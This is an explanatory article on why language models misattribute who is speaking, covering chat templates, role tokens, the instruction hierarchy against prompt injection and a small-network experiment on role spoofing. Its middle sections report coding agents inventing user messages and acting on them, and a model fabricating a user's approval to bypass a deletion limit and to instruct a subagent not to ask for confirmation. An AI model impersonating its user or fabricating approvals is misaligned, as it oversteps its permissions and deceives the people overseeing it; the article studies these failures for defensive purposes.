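# Why language models lose track of who is speaking

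## How a stream of unlabelled text becomes a conversation

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues. Chatbots and coding agents run on such models. In one session, a coding agent might read a company's standing instructions, a programmer's requests, files, web pages, and its own earlier replies. The network receives all of this as a single sequence, and only other symbols in that sequence mark where one contributor stops and the next begins.

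The *source* of a passage is whoever or whatever produced it, such as a user, the model, a tool, or an author someone else is quoting. Models sometimes get the source wrong, an error called *misattribution*. For example, an agent may treat a sentence on a web page as an order from its user, or treat its own words as permission from someone else. Misattribution matters more now that agents can send email and delete files.

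During *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict a very large body of text, most of which has no consistent record of who wrote what. *Chat tuning* later turns the model into an assistant by training it on conversations in which every message is labelled with its speaker.

### Predicting the next token

Before text reaches the network, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, short strings of characters from a fixed list. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Lo and colleagues, 2024) examined a widely used tokenizer with a list of 50,280 entries and found that most kinds of prose came to between 1.15 and 1.28 tokens per word.

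A language model is a conditional probability distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁), which gives the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far. For each token in the training text, the training program computes a penalty called the *loss*, equal to −log of the probability the model gave that token. The loss is 0.69 if the probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. The program adjusts the model to reduce the average loss, in current practice over trillions of tokens.

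In pretraining, the network is trained only to predict the next token. It learns spelling, French history or a particular novelist's habits only insofar as they improve that prediction, and it gets no separate reward for identifying who wrote a passage.

### What a corpus keeps of its authors

On a forum page, usernames, indentation and shaded boxes around quotations show who is speaking. Corpus builders convert such pages to plain text, and how much of this information survives depends on the site and the builder.

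In *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text, each Stack Exchange document contains a question, all its answers and the comments on both. The accepted answer comes first and the rest follow in order of votes, so a passage later in the document may well have been written earlier. Each Ubuntu chat document contains a full day of messages from one channel, excluding system notices and known bots. The collection includes British parliamentary debates as complete sessions. The compilers removed the Project Gutenberg header and footer from each of the site's books. The header ordinarily states the title and author, though a title page inside the book may survive.

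Dolma removed the thread structure from Reddit entirely because doing so gave the best benchmark scores. It compared three formats using a one-billion-parameter model: whole threads, indented to show who was replying to whom; partial threads set out as dialogue; and every post and comment as a separate document with no link to its thread. Soldaini and colleagues suspected that dialogue formatting brought in short and repetitive material. The benchmarks were mostly science questions, reading comprehension and common sense, and none tested whether a model could tell who had said something. Optimising for them therefore gives a builder no reason to notice what is lost when comments are separated from their threads.

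Other kinds of text mark speakers differently. Plays print a name before each speech. Interviews may use "Q" and "A", or bold type, which is lost when the page is converted to plain text. Novels leave much of their dialogue without a "she said".

Quotation makes it harder to tell who is speaking. *Building a Swedish Open-Domain Conversational Language Model* (2021) prints a sample of its training text from the Flashback forum, in which a user asks whether to cool a computer processor with air or water. The next post opens with an anonymised label for a second user, followed by the Swedish word for "quote", the first user's label and the first user's entire question, so the same sentences appear under two names. Philosophers distinguish between *use and mention*, and here the first user used the words to ask a question, while the second only mentioned them. A reader has to keep track of nested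 labels to know which is which. The network often could not have done so, because the developers cut threads into records of at most 400 tokens, and a record can begin in the middle of an exchange.

### Why the loss rewards guessing the author anyway

With labels this patchy, one might expect a network to learn nothing about authors. It learns a lot, because the author is a hidden cause of the text and guessing hidden causes improves prediction. Suppose each document has one author *a*. The probability of a document *x* is then a mixture over everyone who might have written it:

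p(x) = Σₐ p(a) p(x | a)

Here p(a) is how often author *a* turns up in the corpus, and p(x | a) is how likely that author is to write *x*. For the next token this becomes

p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) = Σₐ p(a | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) p(xᵢ | a, x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

so a good prediction needs a running guess, p(a | x₁…xᵢ₋₁), about who is writing. Each new token updates the guess. If one candidate uses a word ten times as often as another, seeing that word multiplies the odds between them by ten. Topic works the same way, since a paragraph on bond yields makes some authors likelier than others. So does a name: "HAMLET." at the start of a line moves nearly all the weight onto one voice. (A play has many voices, so there *a* has to change from speech to speech, but the reasoning carries over.) The formula pools all of this evidence into one guess. Nothing in it gives a printed name a higher standing than a turn of phrase.

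The best-known statement of this idea is *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022), by Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT. He argued that a network predicting text sometimes infers approximate beliefs and goals of whoever produced it, and that these inferences then steer what it generates. In his example, a text sets out to present the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. The text is unusual and presumably false, but to continue it plausibly, a model needs some idea of what else such a writer believes.

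Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article lists ten propositions believed by a single author, who is equally likely to be any of the three types. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 such articles, with no information about who wrote them.

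Inferring the author reduces the network's prediction loss. Suppose that the A-set and the B-set are the same size and share nothing. In an article by an A-type author, a network that ignored authorship would keep dividing its probability between the two sets, giving each proposition half the probability it could have had. This would add log 2, or 0.69, to the loss for each proposition, and 6.9 over the article. For a network that infers the author, the added loss is at most log 3, about 1.1, for the whole article, because the correct author type had a one-third share of the mixture from the start. The odds of an A-type over an O-type author are 2 to 1 after one A-proposition and 32 to 1 after five.

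The trained network behaved much as this predicts. Of the articles it generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type and 36% only with an O-type. A linear classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. If each token is one proposition, an ideal reasoner under the assumptions above would score 97.9%, so the classifier did about as well as possible. The internal state also affected what the network wrote. When Andreas set it to its average over A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

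A toy world with three kinds of author proves little about the internet, and Andreas said explicitly that real models only approximate the picture. He also gave an example from real text. In 2017, Alec Radford and two colleagues at OpenAI trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings, and found one unit whose value distinguished positive reviews from negative ones with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at an extreme value controlled the sentiment of the text the network generated.

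There is also direct evidence that knowing who wrote a text can lower a model's loss. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch, each on 643,041 tokens by one of eight novelists, and measured their loss on held-out books. In all ten repetitions, every network had its lowest loss on its own author. Both vocabulary and grammar contributed. The networks still reliably distinguished six of the eight authors when only content words were left in, and five when only function words such as "the" and "of" were left in.

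Those were separate networks, each of which modelled one writer. A frontier model has to represent all its authors in one set of weights, and current models do this remarkably well. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single texts, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, although nobody had made the reviews or their authorship public. Accuracy depends heavily on the model's exposure to the writer. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as very familiar, but of under 2% of texts by people it rated as unknown to it.

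### Who writes like this, and how did it get here

So a model can mistake a web page for its user without being generally bad at working out who wrote things, because recognising an author is a different task from tracking which channel a text came through.

Suppose a user pastes in an email from her manager and asks for a summary. The email sounds like a manager, and a model could probably infer a fair amount about him from it. But it arrived inside the user's message, so if it contains the sentence "send me the figures by noon", the assistant should not send anything. The channel a passage came through depends on how it was delivered. The wording usually suggests the right channel but cannot prove it, because a person can type any text into a message.

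A model might use two kinds of evidence to work out who is speaking. *Content cues* lie in the wording, style or meaning of a passage. For example, a short command probably comes from a user, and a block of machine-readable data probably comes from a tool. *Structural cues* lie in tags, separators and position. Pretraining rewards attention to both, since a network that ignored the names in a play would predict the speeches badly. However, the names and the style agree in most of the corpus, and the network cannot learn from those passages which to rely on when they conflict. The names are also ordinary text that any author could have typed. Andreas suggested that explicitly annotating even a few documents with information about their authors' beliefs and goals might help, and developers have since tried this in several forms.

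### From the chat window to the token stream

The first chat labels were borrowed from the dialogue in pretraining text. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) recounts the history. Someone who sent GPT-3 the question "What is 1+1?" in 2020 might get back "What is 2+2?", because a list of sums is a plausible continuation. People therefore typed "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. Pretraining had included plenty of dialogue in that format, so an answer was the likely next text after "Assistant:". The labels had no special status and, like the rest of the text, served only as hints about what kind of document this was.

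With ChatGPT, in 2022, software began inserting the labels instead of the user, and they became *roles*. Engineers added more roles as they ran into new problems. A tool role carried the results of function calls, and agents later came to receive nearly everything from the outside world through it. A reasoning role let models work through a problem before answering, separately from the reply that the user sees.

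Chat software today shows a question and its answer in separate bubbles, but it assembles the conversation into one long string according to fixed rules, called the *chat template*. If somebody asks an assistant what day it is, the string typically starts with a marker that opens a message, the word "system", the developer's instructions and a marker that closes the message. Then comes another opening marker, the word "user", the question and a closing marker. The model may generate a few lines of reasoning and a request to a calendar tool for the date, and the software adds the tool's result under the word "tool". Finally, the software ends the string with another opening marker and the word "assistant". The network predicts the rest one token at a time until it produces a closing marker.

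If the person asks a follow-up question, the string contains the whole exchange, including the model's previous answer, with the new message at the end. The model has no separate record of what it said. Ye and colleagues point out that anyone who edits the string therefore edits that history, and if they delete an exchange, the network has no trace of it.

The markers are *special tokens*. Each has its own entry in the tokenizer's list, and only the chat software can insert it. If a user or a web page spells out the same characters, the tokenizer breaks them into several ordinary tokens, so the network receives the imitation and the real marker as different symbols. In many templates, the role word that follows is an ordinary token, identifiable as genuine only by its position directly after a real marker. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing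 in LLMs*, note that a model can therefore determine the role exactly by looking back to the most recent special token that opens a message and reading the role word after it. A network with two layers could carry out this method.

Developers often introduce these markers late in training. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models in which the tokens that mark assistant messages and reasoning were not trained until after pretraining. Until then, each token's *embedding*, the list of numbers by which the network represents it, kept the random values it was given at the start. Introducing these untrained tokens destabilised training in the larger model, so the developers reset each one's embedding to the average of the embeddings of the ordinary tokens that spell out its name. This was a sensible fix, but it meant that a genuine reasoning tag started as an average of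 the same tokens that would make up an imitation. Later training can make the genuine tag and the imitation easier to distinguish, but the report includes no test of how far it did.

Calling the text that precedes chat tuning "unlabelled" is a slight simplification. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes using one dedicated separator token to mark up question-and-answer data during pretraining. Instruction-style text without such tokens is more common. It makes up 1.4% of the pretraining mix for the smaller Laguna model, and about 6% of the 100-billion-token mixture in a later phase of base training for *Olmo 3* (2025). Modern base models are thus trained on some deliberately included dialogue, but it is a small share of their data. In much of the rest, style and topic were often the best available evidence of who was speaking.

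Chat tuning then changes which tokens count. The network reads the full string, but the training program computes the loss only on the assistant's part, a practice called *loss masking*:

L = −Σᵢ mᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

where mᵢ is 1 for tokens the assistant should learn to produce (in newer models this includes its reasoning) and 0 for everything from the user or a tool. The masked text still matters, because the network reads it in order to predict the reply. But the network no longer has to predict what a user would say next, and a user tag affects the loss only through its effect on the assistant's words. Now suppose that in nearly every training conversation the user's messages also sound like a user's. Then a network that goes by the sound and a network that goes by the tag will predict the same replies, and the loss cannot tell them apart. Edelman and colleagues make this argument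 about training in general: several mechanisms fit the training conversations almost perfectly, and only one of them is correct.

### Authority by role

This became a security problem when developers made a message's authority depend on its role. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed that models gave a stranger's text on a web page about the same weight as the developer's own instructions, so a page could hijack an assistant by telling it to ignore what came before (a *prompt injection*). They proposed ranking messages by role, with system messages at the top, then user messages, then the model's own outputs, and tool results at the bottom. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction when it fits with the higher ones and otherwise ignore it or refuse. To teach this, the OpenAI team split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces,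 placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as though it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranking one. Applied to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the method improved defence against attempts to extract the system message by 63%. It also increased resistance to jailbreaks by over 30%, although the training data contained none, but it made the model refuse some harmless requests. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels. But a ranking of roles protects anyone only if the model identifies the roles correctly. If it mistakes a web page's sentence for its user's, it will obey that sentence even though it is following the hierarchy as trained.

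Models misattribute text even though the stream contains source markers and there is an exact way to read them. One possible reason is that training never produced an ability to track sources. In that case, models should make mistakes even in ordinary conversations, where wording, layout and tag all indicate the same source. The other possibility is that models have the ability but rely on the wrong evidence. They would then look competent in ordinary use but fail under *conflicting cues*, when the content or layout suggests one source and the true tag indicates another. A developer would have to build a missing ability, but could perhaps redirect an existing one to the right evidence.

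## A coding agent that took its own words for its user's

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, consists of a Claude model and a surrounding program called the *harness*. The harness assembles the token stream, runs the commands the model requests and shows the conversation on screen. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Gareth Dwyer (2026) described two sessions in which the agent wrote a message in his voice and then treated it as if he had sent it.

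In the first, Dwyer asked the agent to preview an article he was writing and list the five worst typos or errors. It found five real ones. The next message, which Dwyer had not written, read, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." The agent published the draft with the errors. When Dwyer asked whether it had really done that, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then fixed the errors and redeployed, so the mistake did him little harm.

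In the second session, the agent failed to finish a search for cheap flights. It asked whether to run the search again for the missing routes, then answered as if it were the user. It said that was enough, thanks, that the $875 fare from Amsterdam to Johannesburg looked like the best deal, and that "I" would check the Paris route manually.

In April 2026, Young described a similar pattern in *Edward James Young's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. He reported that Claude Code sometimes invented user messages while it monitored training runs in an unattended loop. Between checks, it would write a message beginning with "Human:" and act on it. Some of these messages were instructions to change how it monitored the run, and it followed them. Young, a co-founder of Geodesic Research who previously worked at the UK AI Security Institute, saw this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and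 4.7.

Another participant in the thread posted an excerpt in which the agent asked whether to commit some code (save it to the project's history). Then a notice appeared that a background agent had finished, followed by "Yes, please commit" and an instruction to change a default setting. The user interrupted to say they had not typed that, and the agent disregarded it.

Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, collected further examples. One agent wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to an expensive AI chip, and then attributed the order to its user. Nwaneri, in *Who Said What to Whom*, describes an agent that asked "Commit these changes?" When the developer asked what changes it meant, the agent began committing them. It had not invented a message, but had apparently taken its own question as the order.

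These are all user reports, and nobody knows how often the error happens. People post sessions that went strangely, without counting the ones that went normally. Dwyer saw the error a few times in one day and then not again for months.

### The software or the model

An explanation has to cover both why the agent wrote a message in the user's voice and why it then treated that message as the user's.

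Dwyer thought the harness was somehow labelling the model's internal reasoning as user messages, which would explain why the model was so confident that he had written them. Testing this would require the raw token record, the exact sequence that the network read and produced, including the markers. If Dwyer is right, the record shows the sentence first where the model produced it, as reasoning or as part of a reply, and again after a genuine user marker in the input to a later step. That would mean the harness applied the wrong label and the network read it correctly.

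Others think the model wrote user-like text in its own turn and then mistook it for the user's. If so, the sentence would appear in the record inside an assistant message, with no user marker before it, and any "Human:" in front of it would be ordinary text. A third possibility is that the model itself produced the marker that closes its turn and then the one that opens a user turn. Harnesses normally stop the model at the closing marker, so this would require a fault in both the model and the harness.

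No one appears to have published such a record for any of these sessions. Dwyer's follow-up links to a full transcript of one session, but a transcript shows messages after the software has sorted and labelled them, and people disagree about that sorting.

The indirect evidence suggests that the model wrote the messages. "Please deploy" reads like something a user types to an agent, not like mislabelled reasoning. One participant in Young's thread noticed that the invented message resembled their own dictated ones, which would make sense if the model was predicting what that user would write next. The problem also seems to affect more than one harness. *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a complaint on the support forum of the code editor Cursor, describes the same behaviour there. Dwyer added an update saying he doubted his explanation after readers reported similar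 errors with other models and on ChatGPT's website. Some readers had noticed the errors mostly in very long conversations.

It is less clear why the agent then treats the message as the user's. In the "Yes, please commit" excerpt, the line has the same bullet as the agent's other output, whereas the user's typing follows a prompt sign, so at least the display did not attribute it to the user. Measurements inside other models show that user-like wording moves a passage's internal representation towards the user role. But the harness may send the model something different from what it displays, and it gives the "user" role to a lot of text that no user wrote. *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) examined 88 Claude Code conversations and found that 86.7% of the 17,305 entries with that role were not plausibly human input. They were tool results and text that Claude Code had inserted.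 These logs do not show which markers Anthropic's servers add when they turn an entry into tokens, so the model may receive finer distinctions. If it does not, the user label is weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

Harness faults can change what the model reads. In a postmortem on Claude Code, Anthropic described a bug that passed several code reviews and tests, then kept dropping the model's earlier reasoning from later requests. But that bug removed text, and Dwyer's explanation requires a bug that relabels text.

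Anthropic came closest to addressing the problem in the release notes for version 2.1.205 of Claude Code, where it said that each notification from a background task now includes a statement that no person has typed anything, so that the agent does not act on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". This suggests a mixed cause, in which a notification arrives where the user's answer would normally come and the model supplies the answer. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) lists a bug report that fits the same pattern. The model invented tool output, "and even a user instruction", when a batch of parallel commands was partly cancelled or seemed to return nothing. Anthropic's added statement is also text in the token stream, so it helps only if the model gives it more weight than the invented approval.

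The agent's own explanations are weak evidence. When the developer in Nwaneri's case showed Claude a screenshot, it attributed the mistake to subagents (other agents working on parts of the task) updating the conversation history out of sync. That may be true, but a model's only information about the harness is the text it receives.

### What Anthropic measures

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on testing, with each major model. Its cards include a measure of *hallucinated inputs*. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set asks for work that needs a tool the model does not have, such as a way to run code. The other refers to missing attachments or contains unfilled placeholders. The model fails if it claims to have the tool or makes up the missing content. In one result, Mythos Preview avoided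 the error 84.8% of the time. The test does not check for invented user messages, so it cannot be used to estimate how often Dwyer's error occurs.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that the model hallucinates inputs less often than previous models. The card also describes a case from Anthropic's internal use that is much closer to Dwyer's. Someone had asked Fable 5.1 to count consecutive alerts that received no human response. It claimed that a user with an invented name had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. Anthropic groups this with other erratic behaviour that its automated monitoring found in under 0.001% of completions. That figure combines different kinds of behaviour at one company and includes only what the monitoring caught.

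### What models write in the user's place

If models do write these messages, they must be able to produce the user's side of a conversation, although chat tuning usually computes no loss on it. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) tested this ability in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*. They gave 11 open models a question, let each one answer, then opened a user message with the proper marker and let the same model continue. A separate model judged whether the continuation was a genuine follow-up that reacted to the conversation. Its judgements agreed fairly well with human annotators' (κ = 0.726, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

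At temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable next token, genuine follow-ups were rare. Across eight Qwen3.5 models of increasing size, accuracy on school maths problems rose from 41.6% to 96.8%, but none wrote a genuine follow-up more than 1% of the time. The three model families failed in different ways. The table pools five datasets and leaves out some rarer categories.

| Written under the user's role | Qwen3.5 | gpt-oss | GLM-4.7 |
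|---|---|---|---|
| The original question again | 78.5% | 11.9% | 20.2% |
| The assistant's answer again | 0.0% | 70.2% | 23.0% |
| Planning, in the assistant's manner | 0.4% | 6.8% | 43.0% |
| A fragment or nothing | 16.6% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| A plausible follow-up | 2.1% | 4.2% | 1.9% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss models made roughly the opposite of the mistake that Dwyer's agent seems to have made. They wrote the assistant's words in the user's turn, even right after a real user marker.

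Genuine follow-ups became much more common when the software also sampled less probable tokens. At temperature 1, Qwen3.5-27B's rate rose from 0% to 22% on the maths problems and from 1.5% to 35.9% on a set of hard science questions. Ending the assistant's answer with a question such as "What do you think?" raised the larger gpt-oss model's rate from 1.3% to 25.7% on an instruction-following test. It barely affected GLM-4.7 and slightly lowered the rates of the two Qwen models tested. This effect may be relevant to the flight search and commit cases, where the agent had just asked its user something.

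Shekkizhar and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on about 5,000 examples of collaborative conversation, training it only on the assistant's turns. Genuine follow-ups rose from 1–2% to 46–48% on two test sets, although maths accuracy fell from 62.9% to 40.3%. So a model can get much better at writing its user's lines without being trained on them directly. This weakens a suggestion in Young's thread that the invented messages are a sign that Anthropic trained Claude to predict users.

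None of the 11 models was Claude, and none was working as an agent. The experiment also started a user turn for the model to fill in, whereas Dwyer's agent seems to have begun speaking for him unprompted. The results make it plausible that a model could write such a message, but they do not explain why it would do so in its own turn.

### Mistaken identity in 2021

Dialogue models confused themselves with their partners well before coding agents existed. In *Am I Me or You?*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned Facebook's BlenderBot on conversations from a fantasy role-playing game. The model received its character's name and description, its partner's name and the setting. In one example, it was playing a guest who meets a thief in a barn, and it said, "I am your thief! I am here to steal from you!" People who chatted with the model marked mistaken identity in 6.45% of its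 utterances and at least once in 35.1% of conversations. The rate for human players was 1.34% of utterances.

BlenderBot could read only the last 128 tokens, which might have left out its character's description. Shuster and colleagues extended this to 1,024 tokens, enough for every conversation in full, but the rate rose slightly, to 7.35%. With about 100 conversations per model, the increase could be chance, but there was no sign of improvement. In one example they examined, the model attended mostly to words that appeared in both the context and its reply, and hardly at all to the characters' names.

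They also tried training the model to identify who was speaking as well as to reply. The part that identified the speaker picked the right character out of 427 about 87% of the time, yet mistaken identity in the replies rose to 10%. The network contained the information needed to identify the speaker but did not reliably use it when replying. Making the model attend again to the names and descriptions as it wrote cut the rate to 4%. Combining a version of this with a classifier that chose the most in-character of several candidate replies cut it to 2.23%.

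Since then, developers have begun marking roles with special tokens, and models can process hundreds of times more text at once. BlenderBot's mistakes only affected its conversations, but an agent can act on its mistakes.

### Who gave permission

An agent learns what it may do from the user's turn. Some permission checks happen outside the model, with the harness pausing before a command until the user approves it. An invented message cannot get past that kind of check. In Nwaneri's case, the agent eventually put up an approval box, and the developer rejected it. Dwyer ran his agents with such prompts switched off, so little except the model's own reading of the conversation could keep an invented "Please deploy" from leading to a published article.

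Readers told Dwyer not to give an agent so much access. He replied that this missed the point, since restricting access does not explain the error. The advice is still sound, because it limits the damage whether the harness or the model is at fault. But it is hard to follow for work like Young's monitoring loops, which are useful because nobody has to approve each step.

A check is weaker if the model itself reports what the user said. In one case Anthropic describes, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation beginning "Bypass limit for deletes please", which the user had never written. In another case, a subagent refused to post a code review without direct orders from the user. Fable 5.1 noted in its reasoning that an instruction in a new session's first prompt might pass as the user's. It then tried to start another subagent with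 a message that claimed to be from the user, by name, and said not to ask for confirmation again. The user had only said "post". A separate safety check blocked the command. The model's reasoning had identified the source correctly, so this was impersonation rather than misattribution, but the new subagent would still have received a false approval.

One commenter in Young's thread worried that training could encourage agents to invent user messages. An agent under pressure both to obey its user and to finish a task could satisfy both by inventing a message that permits a shortcut. Both invented messages in Dwyer's case excused the agent from unfinished work, but real users often say similar things, so two examples are weak evidence. A better test would be whether invented messages grant permission more often than real ones at the same point in a task.

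## A small model trained in stages learns to judge the speaker by content

The reports about Claude Code describe errors but cannot show how training produced them. Anthropic's training runs are private, and repeating one with a single change would be very expensive. Edelman and colleagues instead invented a language so simple that a network can learn it in 1,100 training steps. They trained small networks on it in stages that imitate a chatbot's training, then tested which evidence the networks used to work out who had spoken. This comes close to a direct test of the idea that unlabelled pretraining followed by chat tuning causes misattribution, but it lacks one important comparison.

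### A rule that two layers can carry out

The networks are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer processes text in layers, and in each layer an operation called *attention* lets every position collect information from earlier ones. One layer is not enough to read a role tag, because the role word is an ordinary token that is part of a tag only when the marker comes before it.

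Two layers are enough. In the first, each position attends to the one before it and records whether a genuine opening marker is there. In the second, the position where the model is about to write attends to the latest role word recorded as following one and copies it.

Ordinary training often produces mechanisms like this. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes pairs of attention operations, in different layers, that continue repeated patterns. If a novel has already mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and the word "Mrs" appears again, the pair raises the probability of "Dalloway". Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, explain why this takes two layers. The second layer can match the new "Mrs" to the old "Dalloway" only after the first has copied the old "Mrs" onto the position of "Dalloway".

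Edelman and colleagues worked out by hand a set of weights that reads the tag. Slightly simplified, the second layer gives each earlier position *j* a score and reads almost entirely from the highest:

score(j) = β(nⱼ + gⱼ + ηfⱼ) + κj

Here nⱼ is 1 if the word at *j* is "user" or "tool", gⱼ is 1 if a genuine opening marker stands directly before that word, and fⱼ is 1 if an imitation spelled out in ordinary tokens does. The term κj favours recent positions, and β is large enough that recency only breaks ties. The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how much an imitation counts. They proved that at η = 0 the network gets the role right in every conversation up to a fixed length, whatever text a user or tool message contains. At η = 1, the network treats an imitation exactly like a genuine marker.

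With other weights, the same two layers use the wording instead of the markers to identify the speaker. Each word gets a score, the logarithm of how many times more likely a user is than a tool to write it. The first layer averages the scores of the words before the reply, and the second uses that average to classify the speaker, with a positive value meaning "user".

One small network can therefore follow any of three rules. They agree on ordinary conversations, and conflicting cues tell them apart:

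| Rule | Ordinary conversation | Misleading content | Imitation markers | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the wording | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Go by the latest marker, genuine or not | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Go by the latest genuine marker | right | right | right | right |

The entries for the wording rule hold with high probability when messages are long and distinctive enough, and the others hold always.

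### Three stages of training

The invented language has three roles: user, tool and assistant. Edelman and colleagues drew four random sets of word frequencies, one each for user messages, tool messages, assistant replies to a user and assistant replies to a tool. Each word in a message is drawn independently from the relevant set, so the language has no grammar or meaning. But as with real agents, the right reply depends on who spoke before it. Messages average 32 words, and a conversation has at most 256 tokens.

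*Pretraining* lasted 500 steps, with 512 conversations in each. In 90% of the conversations, nothing showed where a message began or who had written it. The other 10% had role words and ordinary tokens that opened and closed each message. The network learned to predict every token. This mix stands in for a corpus in which most text has no labels and people typed any labels it has, although the real proportion of labeled text is hard to know.

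*Chat tuning* lasted 200 steps. Every message now had real special tokens, which the network had never seen, and its wording always matched its role. The loss covered only the assistant's words.

The third stage lasted 400 steps and imitated the training developers use against prompt injection. In half of the conversations, some user or tool messages contained words drawn according to the other role's word frequencies. The assistant's replies still followed the true role, so a network that inferred the role from the wording would predict them badly. None of these conversations contained imitation markers.

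To find out which role a network had inferred, Edelman and colleagues checked whether its probabilities for the next word of a reply were closer to the frequencies for answering a user or to those for answering a tool. Even a network that hedged between the two would therefore count as right or wrong.

They trained 64 networks from different random starting points and gave them the four tests in the table above. For misleading content, they filled a message with the other role's words. For imitation markers, they made a message appear to end and one from the other role begin, then continued with the true role's words. The last test combined the two by following the imitation marker with the other role's words.

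### From wording to typed labels

By the end of chat tuning, the networks were almost perfect on ordinary conversations. They also handled imitation markers correctly when the wording matched the real role. But when the content was misleading, they chose the wrong role, with or without imitation markers. This pattern fits the first rule, as do the attention maps. When the network was about to reply, nearly all its attention went to nearby content words, even though it had just trained on 102,400 conversations in which every message had a genuine marker.

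The network succeeded against imitation markers because it made almost no use of any markers, genuine or false. A developer who ran only that test might wrongly conclude that the network could distinguish between them.

The third stage corrected the networks' weakness on misleading content but created one on imitation markers, which they had previously handled well. They still did well on ordinary conversations. The combination of both cues still misled them, though slightly less often than before. Their attention had moved from the content words to the latest role word at the start of a message, whether or not the marker in front of it was genuine. The networks had learned the second rule. They did not settle at any stage on the third rule, the only one that works in all four tests.

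Networks with three layers behaved much the same, as did both sizes when the misleading text was always in a tool message and was written to look like a user's. The attention maps are averages over all 64 networks and omit weak connections, so they show a typical pattern rather than everything that happens in any one network. Heavy attention to a word doesn't prove that the word determined the output, but here the networks' answers changed as one would expect from the maps.

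The design may make the network especially likely to learn the second rule. The imitation markers in the tests are the same ordinary tokens that labelled the speakers, always accurately, in 10% of the pretraining conversations. A network that follows them later is applying a pattern that held in pretraining. The same could happen in a real model, which has been trained on many transcripts with accurate typed labels such as "User:". But Edelman and colleagues did not train a version of the small model without the labelled conversations, so their experiment cannot show how much those conversations contributed.

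### How little the tag can save

A two-layer network can read the tag exactly, but training a two-layer network may not produce that exact rule. Training strengthens the network's reliance on a cue only to the extent that the cue reduces the loss remaining after other cues have been used.

Let *C* be everything the network can see apart from the tag, *R* the role of the preceding message, and *X* the next token of the reply. Without the tag, the lowest possible average loss is H(X | C), the uncertainty about the next token once the content is known. With the tag, it is H(X | C, R). The most that reading the tag can save is therefore

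H(X | C) − H(X | C, R) = I(X; R | C) ≤ H(R | C)

The middle term is the *conditional mutual information*, or how much knowing the role reduces uncertainty about the next token when the content is already known. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) proved in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* that this is essentially the only consistent way to measure the predictive value of an extra piece of evidence when there are three or more possible outcomes. The inequality on the right shows that the role tag's predictive value cannot exceed the uncertainty about the role that remains once the content is known.

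Suppose the language has two words. Users say A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, tools do the reverse, and user and tool messages are equally common. Each A multiplies the odds in favour of a user by four, and each B divides them by four. For a message with eight A's and two B's, the odds that a user wrote it are 4⁶, or 4,096, to 1. That leaves roughly 0.003 bits of uncertainty about the role, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. So for this message, the tag can improve the prediction of the reply by at most that amount.

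Some messages leave more doubt. If a message has five A's and five B's, both speakers are equally likely, and the tag could add a full bit of information. Averaged over all ten-word messages in this example, the tag can add at most about 0.065 bits, and seven-eighths of that comes from the 12% of messages that split five to five or six to four. At 32 words, this average limit falls below 0.001 bits. The toy language does include very short messages, so its tags add some information. But replies to users and tools have different word frequencies, so the reply also reveals the role, and after its first few words the network gains less from using the tag.

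Moving from the second rule to the third brought even less benefit. Neither chat tuning nor the third stage contained imitation markers, so fⱼ in the score formula was 0 at every position, and η was always multiplied by 0. Edelman and colleagues point out that every value of η then gives the same internal states and the same answers. Ignoring imitations therefore brought no benefit, and training gave no basis for preferring one value of η over another.

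The calculation also explains the effect of the third stage. If the wording points to the wrong role in one message out of four, even a long message leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the role, roughly 250 times as much as in the worked example. Training then strongly favors using markers, but it still doesn't favor checking whether they are genuine.

### A failure outside the training distribution

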